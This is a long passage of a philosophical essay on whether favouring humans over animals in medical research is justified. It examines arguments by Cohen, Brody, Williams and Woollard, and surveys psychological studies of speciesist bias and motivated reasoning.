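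Kahane and Caviola believe a view on which rights come in degrees is also closest to what most people already think. Woollard argues for a similar view. She holds that harming a person is especially hard to justify because people's bodies belong to them. She thinks at least some animals' bodies belong to them too, though in a weaker way, so a slightly better overall outcome is not enough to justify harming them.

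To see how such rights would work, suppose that we may harm a monkey only if the gain is at least 20 times the harm, and an ordinary adult only if it is at least 10,000 times. Both numbers are invented. The Parkinson's research passes the monkey's threshold if we count only the successful programme, where the ratio was 133, but fails if we include nineteen failures, which lower the ratio to 6.7. A utilitarian would approve in both cases. This view therefore gives the monkey some protection, while allowing a defender to accept an experiment on monkeys that she would refuse on ordinary people.

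Kagan's idea that status depends on capacities doesn't pass the substitution test by itself. If status depends only on capacities, a human with a monkey's capacities has the monkey's threshold of 20. To raise the human's threshold, Kagan needs his other idea, that what a being could have been also matters. If that raised it to 200, one could consistently allow the successful experiment on monkeys and forbid it on the impaired humans. The critic can then ask why the monkey's threshold is 20 and not 2,000, since the people who choose the number also benefit from the medicine.

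### What an inconsistent answer proves

Someone who would use the monkey but not the similar human, and can find no relevant difference between them, has made at least one mistake, but the test doesn't show which judgment is wrong. A teacher who gives one pupil with a broken wrist extra time in an exam and refuses it to another with the same injury has been unfair, but she could fix this by giving the extra time to both or to neither.

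We can reasonably give up whichever belief we hold less firmly. Most people are more certain that it is wrong to experiment on disabled humans than of any theory about animals, which is why the argument usually ends in a call to protect animals. But a doctor may be nearly as certain that it was right to use dogs to discover insulin. She can keep both beliefs for now and admit that she hasn't found the difference between the two cases, just as a chess player sometimes sees that a move is bad before she can explain why.

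Strong feelings can also be wrong. Steinbock mentions Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery because he thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner. The longer the doctor searches without finding a difference, the less she should rely on her certainty.

Passing the test doesn't justify an experiment either. The Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners were willing to use humans, and a researcher who would hurt anybody for a publication is consistent. Singer's test can identify people who give animals too little weight compared with humans, but people who give both too little weight can still pass it.

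Failing the test doesn't prove selfishness either. A scientist who refuses to use impaired humans gives up cures that might have saved her own life, for the sake of people who can never repay her, so she plainly won't do just anything for medical gain. She may still be selfish towards the monkey if she could see that her reasons for sparing the human also apply to it, but avoids thinking about it because she wants the results.

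Having human parents does separate every human from every monkey. Frey thought this irrelevant, because who your parents were doesn't determine how much you can suffer or what your life is like. Anyone who wants to keep both beliefs without relying on lost possibilities will probably have to argue that he was wrong, and that belonging to the same species is itself a reason to protect someone.

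## Asking whether favouring one's own species can be justified

Many people who would use the monkey and spare the human give the reason that the human is one of us. Some philosophers defend this reason. They admit that it favours our own species but deny that it is selfish, just as a woman isn't selfish for leaving her savings to her nephew rather than to a stranger.

### Cohen and the human kind

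The American philosopher Carl Cohen wrote "I am a speciesist" in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986). He said speciesism is "not merely plausible; it is essential for right conduct". Cohen thought a right is a claim that one party can make against another, and that only beings who understand duties, and can see when their own interests conflict with justice, can make such claims. In his view, animals can't do this, so they have no rights for researchers to violate.

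He still thought we owe animals humane treatment because they can suffer. He believed he had a duty to exercise his dog and take it to the vet, although the dog had no right to either. Similarly, he might have a duty to pay for his son's education even if his son had no right to the money.

Cohen's account of rights seems to exclude people with severe brain damage. He answered that rights depend on the kind of being someone is, not on each person's own capacity for moral judgement. He wrote that "what humans retain when disabled, animals have never had", meaning that a disabled person still belongs to a kind that makes moral choices and an animal does not.

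Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks (1996) replied to Cohen in the journal *Philosophy*, distinguishing two kinds of speciesist. A bare speciesist thinks that species matters in itself, while an indirect speciesist thinks it matters because of something that usually goes with it, such as the ability to reason. They compared bare speciesism to giving a student a better grade because her name is Molly. Because Cohen repeatedly appealed to human abilities, they thought it more charitable to read him as an indirect speciesist.

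If Cohen based humans' protection from harm on their ability to make moral judgements, his appeal to kinds has a problem. A school doesn't pass a pupil who failed the exam because most of his class passed, and it is unclear why one human should get credit for what other humans can do. Cohen could reply that protection from harm isn't a prize for ability, which is true, but then it is odd to make an ability the reason humans have it. LaFollette and Shanks also asked why species should be the group that counts. A man with profound brain damage is a human being, but he is also a primate and a mammal, and most mammals can't make moral judgements. Cohen needs a reason for choosing species other than that it gives him the answer he wants.

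Cohen also argued that if a rodent's pain counts as much as a person's, then either rodents have all the rights that people have or nobody has any. That doesn't follow, because someone can give equal weight to equal pains and still think that people have rights that rats lack. For example, a broken arm may hurt a tourist as much as it hurts a citizen, but only the citizen can vote.

Other defenders appeal to evolution. The ethicist Stephen Post argued that natural selection has given us a "species loyalty" that grew out of favouring our relatives. LaFollette and Shanks replied that this loyalty can't be unavoidable, because some people don't feel it. If it is only a tendency, we have others that we try to control, such as aggression and a preference for people who look like us. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) quotes a similar defence by Lewis Petrinovich, who claimed that biology has set certain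 moral boundaries and gave children, kin and neighbours as examples, though neighbours are an odd choice because biology has little to do with who lives near us.

LaFollette and Shanks also challenged people who justify experiments by pointing to the differences between humans and animals, arguing that the larger the differences, the less we can learn about people from an animal. They reasoned that the parts of a body evolve together, so a species with a very different brain will probably differ in other ways too. Even rats and mice react differently to many chemicals. Only 70% of the chemicals that cause cancer in rats also cause it in mice, and the two species develop tumours in the same place at most 52% of the time. Humans matched rats in 44% of cases and mice in 31%.

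This is a good reason to distrust some cancer tests, but it doesn't refute indirect speciesism. Dogs can't make moral judgements, yet insulin worked in dogs and then in people, because an animal's pancreas can be much like ours even if its mind is very different. The dilemma is more serious for research on the mind. If a monkey separated from its mother can teach us about human grief, it probably feels something like grief, so the experimenter can't defend the research by saying that monkeys have no such feelings.

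### Brody and the family

The American philosopher Baruch Brody offered a defence that doesn't require animals to matter less than people. Sebo (2015), in *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research*, quotes its central comparison. If a mother asks why her children's interests should count more than other children's, there is no good answer, but if she asks why they should count more *for her*, the answer is that they are her children. Brody thought that, similarly, nobody can explain why human interests should count more from every point of view, but it may still be right for humans to give them more weight.

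Brody's view is therefore easier to defend against the charge of selfishness than Cohen's. It involves no claim that humans are superior, and it allows for limits, since a mother who puts her own children first still has duties to other people's. *10.28 Defending Animal Research* (2020), a set of course notes on Brody, contrasts two ways of giving humans priority. The first, found in the American Animal Welfare Act according to the notes, protects animals only where doing so sacrifices no human interest. The second, which Brody defended and the notes associate with European law, weighs animals' interests against ours but discounts them, for example by half.

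He didn't say how large the discount should be. Sebo points out that a discount of 98% would probably justify much of what laboratories do, while a discount of 2% would justify little of it. He adds that the rates philosophers find plausible in other cases are much closer to 2%. In the least favourable of the invented Parkinson's calculations, the harm was 6,000 and the gain only 4,000. A 2% discount reduces the harm to 5,880, so the research is still wrong. A 98% discount reduces it to 120, and the gain is then 33 times the harm. Any discount over a third would change the verdict.

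Sebo also considers four common reasons for giving some people's interests less weight, and argues that none of them supports discounting the interests of laboratory animals.

| Reason for giving less weight | An example among humans | Sebo's reply about laboratory animals |
|---|---|---|
| The others are better off | Future generations may be richer than we are | Laboratory animals are worse off than we are |
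| Everyone has somebody to look after them | Each family looks after its own children | Laboratory animals can't look after one another, and they depend on us |
| Treating everyone equally would ask too much | There may be far more people in the future than there are now | We breed these animals ourselves, so we could avoid the burden by not breeding them |
| We are less sure how our actions will affect them | Someone may not live to enjoy a pension in thirty years | The harm to the animals is nearly certain, while the benefit to patients is not |

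Sebo's replies are convincing as far as they go, but Brody could say that the table leaves out the most important reason. A mother puts her daughter first because she loves her and has brought her up, not because it is an efficient way to share out childcare. Most people think the relationship between them is a reason in itself.

But most members of our species are strangers to us. A technician who has fed a colony of monkeys for ten years has a closer relationship with them than with a patient she will never meet. If relationships justify partiality, she seems justified in favouring the monkeys. Brody has to say that she is related to the patient simply because both are human, and it is hard to see why that connection should resemble the bond between mother and child.

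The English philosopher Mary Midgley took the bond between members of a species more seriously than Singer does. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), she argued that preferring one's own species is natural and differs from racial prejudice. But she thought the preference isn't exclusive, because people have always lived in communities that include other animals. On her view, the technician belongs to more than one group, as most of us do, and isn't confused about whom she should care for.

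### Williams and the human point of view

The best-known defence of favouring humans is a lecture by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, published as *The Human Prejudice*. People in the Renaissance generally believed that humans mattered to God or to the universe, but Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so we are neither important nor unimportant to it. He argued that people who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more *to us*, not that they matter more in absolute terms, as critics of speciesism suppose. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

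Williams's argument is subtler than the one, which the Routleys refuted, that human values can only serve human interests. He thought that concern for animals is part of human life, as the word "humane" suggests. He denied only that we could correct our sympathies by judging them from outside human life.

Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering equally. Williams thought this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet to end the pain. Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu both objected that the observer would take in happiness too, and might find plenty of reasons to keep the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against them. He thinks that anyone who really felt all that suffering would get little consolation from the pleasure. He compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's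 *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother whether he would make everyone happy if it meant torturing one small child, and his brother says no.

Singer and Savulescu make the stronger argument in this exchange. A judge can award fair damages for a broken leg without feeling the pain, and an impartial person can likewise take everyone's pain into account without feeling it. Dostoevsky's scene is also an awkward choice for a defender of animal experiments, because its point is that a benefit to many people can't justify the agony of one innocent victim.

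A more basic objection is that people can criticise human attitudes from a human point of view. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* observe that people who say a monkey's pain matters as much as ours are judging from that point of view too. Similarly, we can call a football referee biased without appealing to a cosmic point of view. Williams has a good answer to critics who accuse us of believing that we are the centre of creation, but he has no answer here to Cobbe's question of why it should matter whose pain it is.

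Williams ended with a story in which wise and fair-minded aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone who rejects all loyalty to the species might have to help them get rid of us. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?" Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right, and that this would take courage. Savulescu suggested that we might resist out of self-interest even if morality told us to give in. Grau fairly complains that Savulescu gives up on finding a moral reason to resist.

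Most people would probably resist and think they were justified. But the story is about self-defence against creatures who want to destroy us, and laboratory monkeys haven't attacked anyone. In an experiment, the humans are in the position of the visitors, who are cleverer and stronger than their victims and sure that the results will be worth it.

Savulescu also argued that caring about species is arbitrary, because species depends only on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would treat them exactly as before, so he concluded that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still regard them as human beings, in the ordinary sense that people used long before anyone had heard of genes. He also cites the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that we don't eat our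 dead. A corpse can't reason or suffer, so our respect for it can't depend on its abilities.

Diamond's example shows that we value human beings as human beings, but not how much we may do to a monkey for their sake. Grau himself finds the case for vegetarianism compelling, and he doesn't try to say when being human should count or how much. Even Williams admitted that critics of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies" towards animals.

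### Whether the loyalty is a prejudice

Williams thought that favouring humans differs in structure from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they invented facts about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. People who favour humans usually give no reason beyond the fact that someone is human. Williams admitted that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes. Savulescu replied that a racist could also give no reason beyond "because he's white", and Grau answered that Williams was describing how racists have actually behaved. Savulescu and Grau may both be right, in which case the difference in structure does little to settle whether favouring humans is justified.

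The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan has a clearer account of prejudice. He thinks we are prejudiced when we hold a belief on evidence we would normally consider too weak. Suppose a woman has a strong intuition that human suffering matters more than equal animal suffering, and she gives similar weight to her intuitions about lying and promising. Kagan thinks she isn't prejudiced, even if she is wrong.

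*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* argues for the same conclusion in another way. Well-informed, sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, and each side can see that the other is as intelligent and honest as itself. A prejudiced belief is irrational, ignores the evidence and comes from bad intentions, so neither side can reasonably call the other prejudiced.

The argument works only if prejudice always has those three features, but the paper says just that having all three is enough to make a belief prejudiced. A kind grandfather who thinks girls can't do mathematics is prejudiced even though he has no bad intentions. The paper does give critics reason not to assume that everyone who disagrees with them is a hypocrite. But selfishness doesn't require malice either, so a critic can give up the word "prejudice" and still say that a sincere speciesist gives the monkey's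 interests too little weight.

### Helping your own child and harming someone else's

*Slandering Speciesism* defends favouring one's own species, but points out that most people think being human is enough to give someone full moral protection, not that it is necessary. They would happily accept the creatures in the bar in *Star Wars* as their equals. The ordinary belief is therefore only about how to treat humans, and accepting it gives nobody a reason to disregard other animals.

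Even if loyalty to our species is a good reason to spare a human with profound brain damage, a defender of medical research still needs a reason to harm a monkey.

A mother may feed her own child before anyone else's. If her child needs a kidney, she may give one of her own and beg other people to volunteer, but she may not take one from another woman's child. Jeff McMahan, a former doctoral student of Williams, explains why in a memoir, *Bernard Williams*. He had assumed for years that Williams must have good arguments for our treatment of animals, and was disappointed when he finally read them. He accepts that a special relationship can give us much stronger reasons to help someone or protect them from harm, but argues that our reasons not to harm someone are no weaker when that person is a stranger, since nobody thinks killing a man is less serious because he isn't one's son.

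McMahan thinks that some relationships justify far more partiality than others. A mother has a much stronger reason to save her own child than to save a stranger, but only a slightly stronger reason, if any, to save a stranger from her own country than one from abroad. He counts membership of the same species among the relationships that justify the least partiality. That seems right for most purposes, since each of us knows very few of the more than eight billion people who share our species.

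A defender of favouring our own species can object that McMahan compares the wrong cases. A mouse is more like another woman's chicken than another woman's child, and surely a mother may kill a chicken to feed her starving daughter. She may if there is nothing else to eat, but she may also kill it to feed a starving child she has never met. Killing the chicken is permissible because a child's life matters so much more than a chicken's, and the child being hers adds very little.

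The same is true of smaller harms to people. If a girl is bleeding to death, her mother may take a stranger's car without asking to get her to hospital, and she may do the same for the girl next door. In each of these cases, whether we may harm someone depends on how much is at stake and how much protection the victim has, not on whom the person doing the harm loves.

Partiality towards our own species can justify helping humans before other animals. A government may spend more on human medicine than on veterinary medicine, and a hospital with one dose of a drug may give it to a patient rather than to a dog. But a researcher who gives a healthy monkey a brain disease is harming it, and she can't justify that by saying that she cares more about humans.

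### How strongly animals are protected from harm

Whether she can justify the harm in some other way depends on how strong the monkey's protection is. Utilitarians think that doing harm is no worse in itself than letting it happen. Most people disagree, and the philosopher Fiona Woollard has worked out what their view implies for animals.

In Woollard's example, Ann is hurrying to hospital and will lose an arm if she is late. On the way she sees Victor drowning. She may go on, although he will die. But if Victor were blocking her way, she couldn't push him into the water, even to save her arm. Woollard explains the difference by saying that each person's body belongs to them, so there are limits to what others can demand of Ann's body, and Ann can't treat Victor's as an obstacle. Both of them must also have some concern for the good of others, which is why Ann would have to stop if saving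 Victor would only get her shoes wet.

Woollard asks how much of this still applies when Victor is an animal. Ann's body still belongs to her, so she needn't spend her life rescuing zebras from lions. This alone makes harming a zebra harder to justify than failing to save it. So the fact that enormous numbers of wild mice die without anyone intervening doesn't justify animal experiments. We may be entitled to leave field mice alone because saving them would take over our lives, but we can avoid inflicting the same suffering on other mice without that sacrifice.

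Woollard thinks a cow's body belongs to the cow. If it didn't, we could kill one cow whenever this saved two. We could even kill one cow to save another because we preferred the colour of the second cow's coat, which Woollard thinks would plainly wrong the cow we killed. A cow acts and suffers through her body, and what happens to it largely determines how well her life goes. But Woollard thinks it belongs to her in a weaker way than a person's body belongs to a person, because a cow can't plan her life around long-term goals, and denying her moral standing doesn't damage her view of herself.

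| May we harm one to benefit others of the same kind? | If an animal's body doesn't belong to it | Woollard's view of animals | Woollard's view of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save another, for a trivial preference | Yes | No | No |
| Kill one to save two | Yes | Not for just any gain | No |
| Infect a few to make a vaccine that saves a large population | Yes | Yes | Not without their consent |

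The last row comes from Woollard's example of a disease that threatens a large population of giraffes. She thinks we may deliberately infect a few of them to produce a vaccine, although we may not do this to unwilling people.

Her account rules out the defence based on loyalty, because the monkey's claim to its own body doesn't depend on how fond we are of patients. But it allows some experiments on other grounds. If we may infect a few giraffes to save many giraffes, it is hard to see why we may never infect a few monkeys to save many people. A critic can answer that the giraffes were already at risk from the disease and that any of them might have benefited from the vaccine, whereas laboratory monkeys would have been in no danger. This makes the giraffe case easier to accept, but it is less clear that the difference is decisive, especially since some of the giraffes the vets infect might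 never have caught the disease.

A defender may still appeal to partiality by giving extra weight to the human gain. With its failures included, the Parkinson's research had a ratio of 6.7, well below the invented threshold of 20 for harming a monkey. If we may count benefits to humans three times because we are human, the ratio rises to 20 and the research just passes.

The example of the mother and the car suggests that we shouldn't do this. If she may not take the car to get a neighbour's daughter to hospital, it is doubtful that she may take it for her own. People sometimes forgive a desperate parent for what they would condemn in anyone else, but a forgivable act can still be wrong, and a research committee isn't a desperate parent. The defender would do better to argue that the monkey's protection is weaker than we supposed. That argument depends on what monkeys are like, so the defender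 would have to explain whether it also applies to humans with similar capacities.

### Telling loyalty from selfishness

Loyalty to one's own species can be innocent or selfish, as loyalty to a family can. Three signs help to tell which it is.

Defensible loyalty to one's own species has limits. Brody's loyalty has them, as long as the discount is well below 100%. Cohen's has some too, since he required humane treatment and wanted researchers to use other methods when they could get the same result. But he also argued that scientists should use more animals, so that animals would take risks that human volunteers were taking, and he set no point at which the harm to animals would be too great for a real reduction in human risk. A good test for a defender is whether she can name an experiment that would benefit people but that she would still refuse to allow. If she can't, her loyalty has no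 limit, like Huxley's "any number" of dogs.

Another test is whether someone who favours her own species would accept the same loyalty in others. LaFollette and Shanks imagine intelligent aliens, called Slugantots, who look like giant slugs. If being human entitles us to favour humans, then being a Slugantot entitles them to favour Slugantots, and experiments on us might help them cure their worst diseases. We could still object to those experiments if loyalty only entitled each species to help its own members first, but not if it also entitled them to harm outsiders.

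Williams discussed Robert Nozick's similar suggestion that cleverer visitors might claim a right to eat us. Williams thought it would be crazy to debate their rights, and that we should simply defend ourselves. That is good advice for anyone in danger, but most of us would also want to say that the visitors were wronging us, and that requires a principle that still applies when we are the stronger side.

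Defensible loyalty doesn't depend on the other side's weakness. Williams noticed that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will, so humans will always act as their trustees. He meant this as a difference between speciesism and racism, but it also bears on how humans should behave as trustees. A trustee may love her own children more than the orphan whose money she manages, and she may spend her whole salary on them. But if she pays their school fees out of the orphan's money, the orphan's failure to object doesn't excuse her.

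## Allowing for bias in the people who judge

Everyone who can judge the arguments over animal experiments belongs to the species that gets the medicines. A court would not let a trustee accused of misspending an orphan's money judge her own case, but here there are no other judges. Some people also have private interests. A researcher may need the grant, a patient may need the drug, and a campaigner may have spent twenty years telling people that the research is useless. These private interests can cancel out if enough people take part, but adding more people would not remove a bias that all humans share.

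Psychologists can look for such a bias by changing one detail of a case, such as the species of the victims, and seeing whether people's verdicts change.

### Who dies and who benefits

*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies that asked 4,662 people, mostly Americans who took part online, when it is right to kill a few individuals to save many. Several of the studies used a story called the vaccine dilemma. A rare virus is about to kill 100 pigs, and scientists can find the right vaccine and save them only by infecting ten healthy pigs, which will die. Some participants rated infecting the ten pigs from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), while others judged the same story about humans, dogs or chimpanzees. The victims and the beneficiaries always belonged to the same species, so a benefit to humans could not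 be a reason to approve of killing the pigs.

In a study of 905 people, the average rating was 2.85 for killing humans and 4.85 for killing pigs. Ratings for killing pandas, dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees were between 4.33 and 4.56. 65% of participants said that no number of lives saved could justify killing ten humans, and 25% said the same about ten pigs.

Another study, of 142 people, changed the beneficiaries as well as the victims.

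| Killed | Saved | Participants who called it right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pigs | 100 humans | 85.9% | 5.78 |
| 10 pigs | 100 pigs | 80.3% | 5.04 |
| 10 humans | 100 humans | 51.4% | 4.12 |
| 10 humans | 100 pigs | 4.2% | 1.83 |

When the benefit of sacrificing pigs went to other pigs instead of humans, only eight fewer people out of 142 approved. Approval should have fallen sharply if people had approved mainly because they wanted the benefit for humans. This suggests their approval came more from a low regard for pigs than from a desire for the benefit.

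Approval of killing pigs to save other pigs doesn't by itself show low regard for them, since a utilitarian who counted pigs fully would also approve. The participants' answers about numbers are better evidence. Asked whether saving enough lives could ever justify killing the ten humans, 76 people said yes if the lives were human, but only 23 said yes if they were pigs' lives. So at least 53 of the 142, more than a third, thought that saving enough humans could justify the killing but that saving any number of pigs could not. They agreed with Huxley, if we put pigs in place of his dogs.

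These participants had nothing to gain from their answers. The short wording also didn't make clear whether the victims would have died anyway, which may have raised approval. A different study of 113 people included stories closer to temptation, in which someone was drawn to a harmful act for a selfish reason, such as winning money, and the act did more harm than good. Participants rated such acts 1.66 on average when the victims were humans and 2.73 when they were pigs, so they condemned harming pigs for selfish reasons, but less firmly.

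### When the animal has the better mind

Many defenders say they put humans first because humans have richer minds. Caviola and colleagues tested this by describing animals with greater capacities than the humans, or by asking participants to imagine that the animals were their own. In each case, participants considered whether to kill some individuals to save more of the same kind.

| Animals | Average rating | Humans | Average rating |
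|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 4.43 | People with severe cognitive impairment, described as less intelligent than the chimpanzees | 3.47 |
| Puppies with an extremely high capacity for pain | 3.80 | Patients in a permanent vegetative state who will never feel anything | 3.10 |
| Dogs that participants imagined as their own | 4.22 | Strangers from a distant country | 3.04 |

The chimpanzee study had 233 participants, who thought the chimpanzees and the patients could suffer about equally. Their ratings differed by about one point out of seven. (The later summary by Kahane and Caviola prints 6.72 and 3.64, a much wider gap than the original study found.)

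People disliked the idea of harming the puppies more than the idea of harming the unconscious patients, but still judged harming the puppies less wrong, so their moral judgments didn't simply reflect what upset them. The answers about dogs also suggest that the bond between members of a species doesn't work like a mother's affection for her child, which counts against one way of defending partiality. Participants who imagined that the dogs were their own felt far closer to them than other participants felt to the strangers, yet the strangers got more protection.

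In a study of 625 people, participants thought it worse to sacrifice fictional aliens who had language and long-term plans than aliens who acted on instinct. Whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference to participants' judgments, which is odd if people base such judgments on suffering. The researchers suspected that they had described the aliens' feelings inadequately.

This doesn't prove that the participants were wrong. Someone who agrees with Kagan that it matters what a being could have been would also protect the patients more than the chimpanzees. But most participants can't have relied only on how intelligent or sensitive the victims were, because they favoured the humans even when the animals scored higher on both.

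### Students with money and children with boats

People give up nothing when they offer an opinion about imaginary pigs, so Caviola's team also ran a study in which they could give up time or money. The team told 208 Oxford students that the university was planning experiments on 50 young pigs or 50 human infants that would be painful but cause no lasting harm. The results would help thousands of sick pigs or sick infants. An advocacy group wanted to stop the project, and each student could help the group by writing arguments or giving up part of a £3 payment. The project and the group were invented, and the students kept their money.

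Of the 200 students whose answers counted, 38% of those who read about infants wrote arguments, and 19% of those who read about pigs did. On average, they offered 52p for the infants and 21p for the pigs. The students who read about infants rated the experiments 4.34 out of 7, slightly on the justified side, so many of them weren't treating humans as untouchable. Those who read about pigs rated the experiments on them 5.39. The students were less willing to protect the pigs, even though humans again had nothing to gain from the pig experiments.

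Children favored humans less than adults did in a study led by the psychologist Matti Wilks, which Kahane and Caviola describe. In the study, 249 American children aged six to ten and 224 adults chose between saving one human and saving one or more animals. Of the adults, 61% saved one human rather than 100 dogs, and more than 77% saved one human rather than 100 pigs. Among the children, 71% chose the 100 dogs and 53% chose the 100 pigs. When the choice was between one dog and one human, 35% of the children chose the dog.

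The children's ratings of how much humans and animals can think and feel were broadly similar to the adults', so the adults' stronger preference for humans doesn't come simply from having learned that pigs are stupid. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people acquire most of the preference for humans as they grow up. But a belief isn't a prejudice just because people acquire it late. We also learn late that strangers' rights matter, and a child may not understand what a parent's death does to a family. The study does undermine the claim that no one can help putting humans so far ahead.

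### What people accept in medical research

An opinion survey can show which arguments the public accepts when asked about real practices. *A multidimensional measure of animal ethics orientation* (Lund, Kondrup and Sandøe, 2019) reports an October 2018 survey of 1,005 Danes. The survey measured agreement with four outlooks on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

The most popular view, averaging 69.4, was that people may use animals for important purposes, such as medical research, if the animals have decent lives and don't suffer unnecessarily. The view that human interests come first averaged 45.8. The view that even serious pain is acceptable for an important enough goal, such as medical research, averaged only 38.0. The average Danish respondent therefore leaned against the sort of experiment that European laboratories classify as severe. Only 13% of the people invited took part,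 and those with strong feelings about animals may have been more likely to reply.

Agreeing that animals shouldn't suffer unnecessarily didn't lead people to buy meat from better-treated animals. Lund and colleagues found that this was mainly because these people weren't worried about how farm animals were already treated. A principle against unnecessary suffering does little to protect animals if the people who hold it assume that all the suffering is necessary.

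People also seem to weigh pain against death differently for animals than for humans. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 149 people to compare someone who tortures victims for fun and lets them go with someone who shoots them painlessly. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average was 3.00 for animals and 4.53 for humans. When 161 Warwick students judged particular victims, they thought torture was worse for all eleven animals, but also for seven of the eleven humans, including a baby and themselves. The first result is therefore less secure for humans.

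Across the three studies, part of the difference came from how much people believed the victims could think and feel. The rest came from an extra reluctance to lose human lives, which played a smaller part in judgements about suffering. If that is right, a judge has more reason to distrust her sense that a mouse's death is trivial than her sense that its pain is bad.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

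Judging suffering still depends on beliefs about what animals feel, and those beliefs can change with our interests. François Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Smokers who know that smoking is harmful can relieve it by quitting or by deciding that the evidence is weak. Most meat-eaters think it wrong to hurt animals unnecessarily, and can relieve the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals don't feel much.

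In experiments that Jaquet cites, people credited animals with fewer mental abilities after eating beef than after eating nuts, and when they expected to eat meat rather than fruit. Other researchers told people how intelligent pigs or tapirs are. The information changed how much people thought tapirs matter but not how much they thought pigs matter, although they agreed that intelligence is important in general.

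These experiments show that people's opinions about animal minds depend partly on what they are eating. We can't tell from them whether James Paget played down animals' pain because it suited him.

Jaquet and Florian Cova then ran three online studies of the belief that human interests matter more. They asked participants how often they ate meat, then had some read about the harm meat-eating does to animals and others read about its effects on health or about growing grain. The meat-eaters who had read about the harm agreed more strongly that humans should come first. So a moral argument on behalf of animals can make readers more attached to the belief it attacks, and someone who finishes an essay by Singer more certain that he is wrong may be reacting in this way.

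How often people ate meat accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly they put humans first, and about 18% of the variation in the belief that eating meat is necessary. The habit needn't have caused the belief, since people who think meat is necessary may eat more of it for that reason. But if convenience does affect beliefs, and does so in medicine too, the belief that researchers have no other way to get their results deserves the most scrutiny, because it excuses everyone involved and few of us can check it.

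The parallel between eating meat and using medicine is imperfect. A diabetic can't give up insulin the way a diner can order something else, and someone who sincerely thinks animal research is necessary feels no conflict when she supports it.

### The argument from biased origins

Jaquet uses these results to argue that we shouldn't trust our feeling that humans matter more. He asks us to imagine a pill that makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learned that you believed it only because of the pill, you would have to stop relying on your belief until you had looked up the battle. In the same way, he argues:

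1. We believe that human interests matter more because we are trying to reduce our cognitive dissonance.
2. That process would lead us to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless we have independent support for it.

Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, reply that people are already speciesist and that dissonance only makes them more so. The participants who had not read about harm to animals also put humans first. Jaquet answers that those participants ate meat too, and so already felt some dissonance. He adds that the 81 vegetarians in his studies tended to reject the belief that humans matter more. But people who already doubted that belief were more likely to become vegetarians, so their answers don't show what meat-eaters would think if they stopped eating meat.

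The children's choices in Wilks's study fit a position between the two. When the choice was one dog or one human, most children didn't pick the dog, which suggests an early preference for humans. The adults' preference was much stronger, so something increased it, though not necessarily guilt about eating meat.

Jaquet later gave a version of the argument that does not involve food. His paper "Speciesism and Tribalism" argues that our intuition comes from a defective process, according to *New publication of F. Jaquet*, an announcement from GREEA, a research group on animal and environmental ethics. The paper's title refers to loyalty to one's own group. This version suits medicine better, since humans benefit from both the loyalty and the drugs.

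Kahane and Caviola consider a stronger argument that combines several suspicious influences. Its first premise is that our intuition that humans matter more comes from concern for mere species membership, group self-interest, a taste for dominance and cognitive dissonance about eating meat. The second is that species and power are irrelevant to how much a being matters, and that self-interest is a poor guide to moral truth. The conclusion is that the intuition gives us no reason to put humans first.

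Some evidence supports the part about dominance. In a study of 257 people, those who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and the belief that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. But racism accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in speciesism, so many people who put humans first are not racists. Caviola says in *The Psychology of Speciesism* that such findings are purely descriptive, and treats what we should make of them as a separate moral question.

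Kahane and Caviola reject the strong argument because they think its first premise is premature and goes too far. Many things influence our moral intuitions, and some, such as differences in mental capacity, may be relevant. They draw the milder conclusion that without the biases we might still rank humans above animals, but by considerably less.

The second premise can also be challenged. Bernard Williams thought that someone's being human is a good reason for other humans to care about them. Anyone who agrees with him will say that a sound intuition should include a concern for species. Jaquet's original argument avoids this problem because it is an objection only to how we came by the belief.

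A belief with a suspect origin can still be true. If a pill made someone believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, the belief would be correct. Similarly, a prisoner would insist on his innocence whether or not he was guilty, so the jury shouldn't count his insistence as evidence, but it would be absurd to convict him for it. The jury has to look at other evidence, such as whether he has an alibi. In the same way, a defender of animal experiments who learns that her confidence is partly self-serving should stop offering it as an argument and examine her other reasons.

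Jaquet goes further and says that once we set aside the belief in human priority, we should accept by default the rival belief that merely biological differences don't matter. But discrediting one belief doesn't show that the other is justified, and Jaquet's conclusion would follow only if the rival belief were less open to bias. People may like to believe in equality because it makes them look fair, and someone who gave up meat ten years ago has her own reason to want animals to matter.

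### Corrections a judge can make

A judge who is willing to accept harm for the greater good isn't necessarily impartial. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) found that, among ordinary people, this willingness is independent of impartial concern for everyone's welfare, although the two usually go together in moral philosophers. In the 905-person vaccine study, people who accepted such harm more readily tended to score higher on speciesism, while people with more impartial concern tended to score lower. A judge who seems able to make hard choices about animal research may simply care less about animals.

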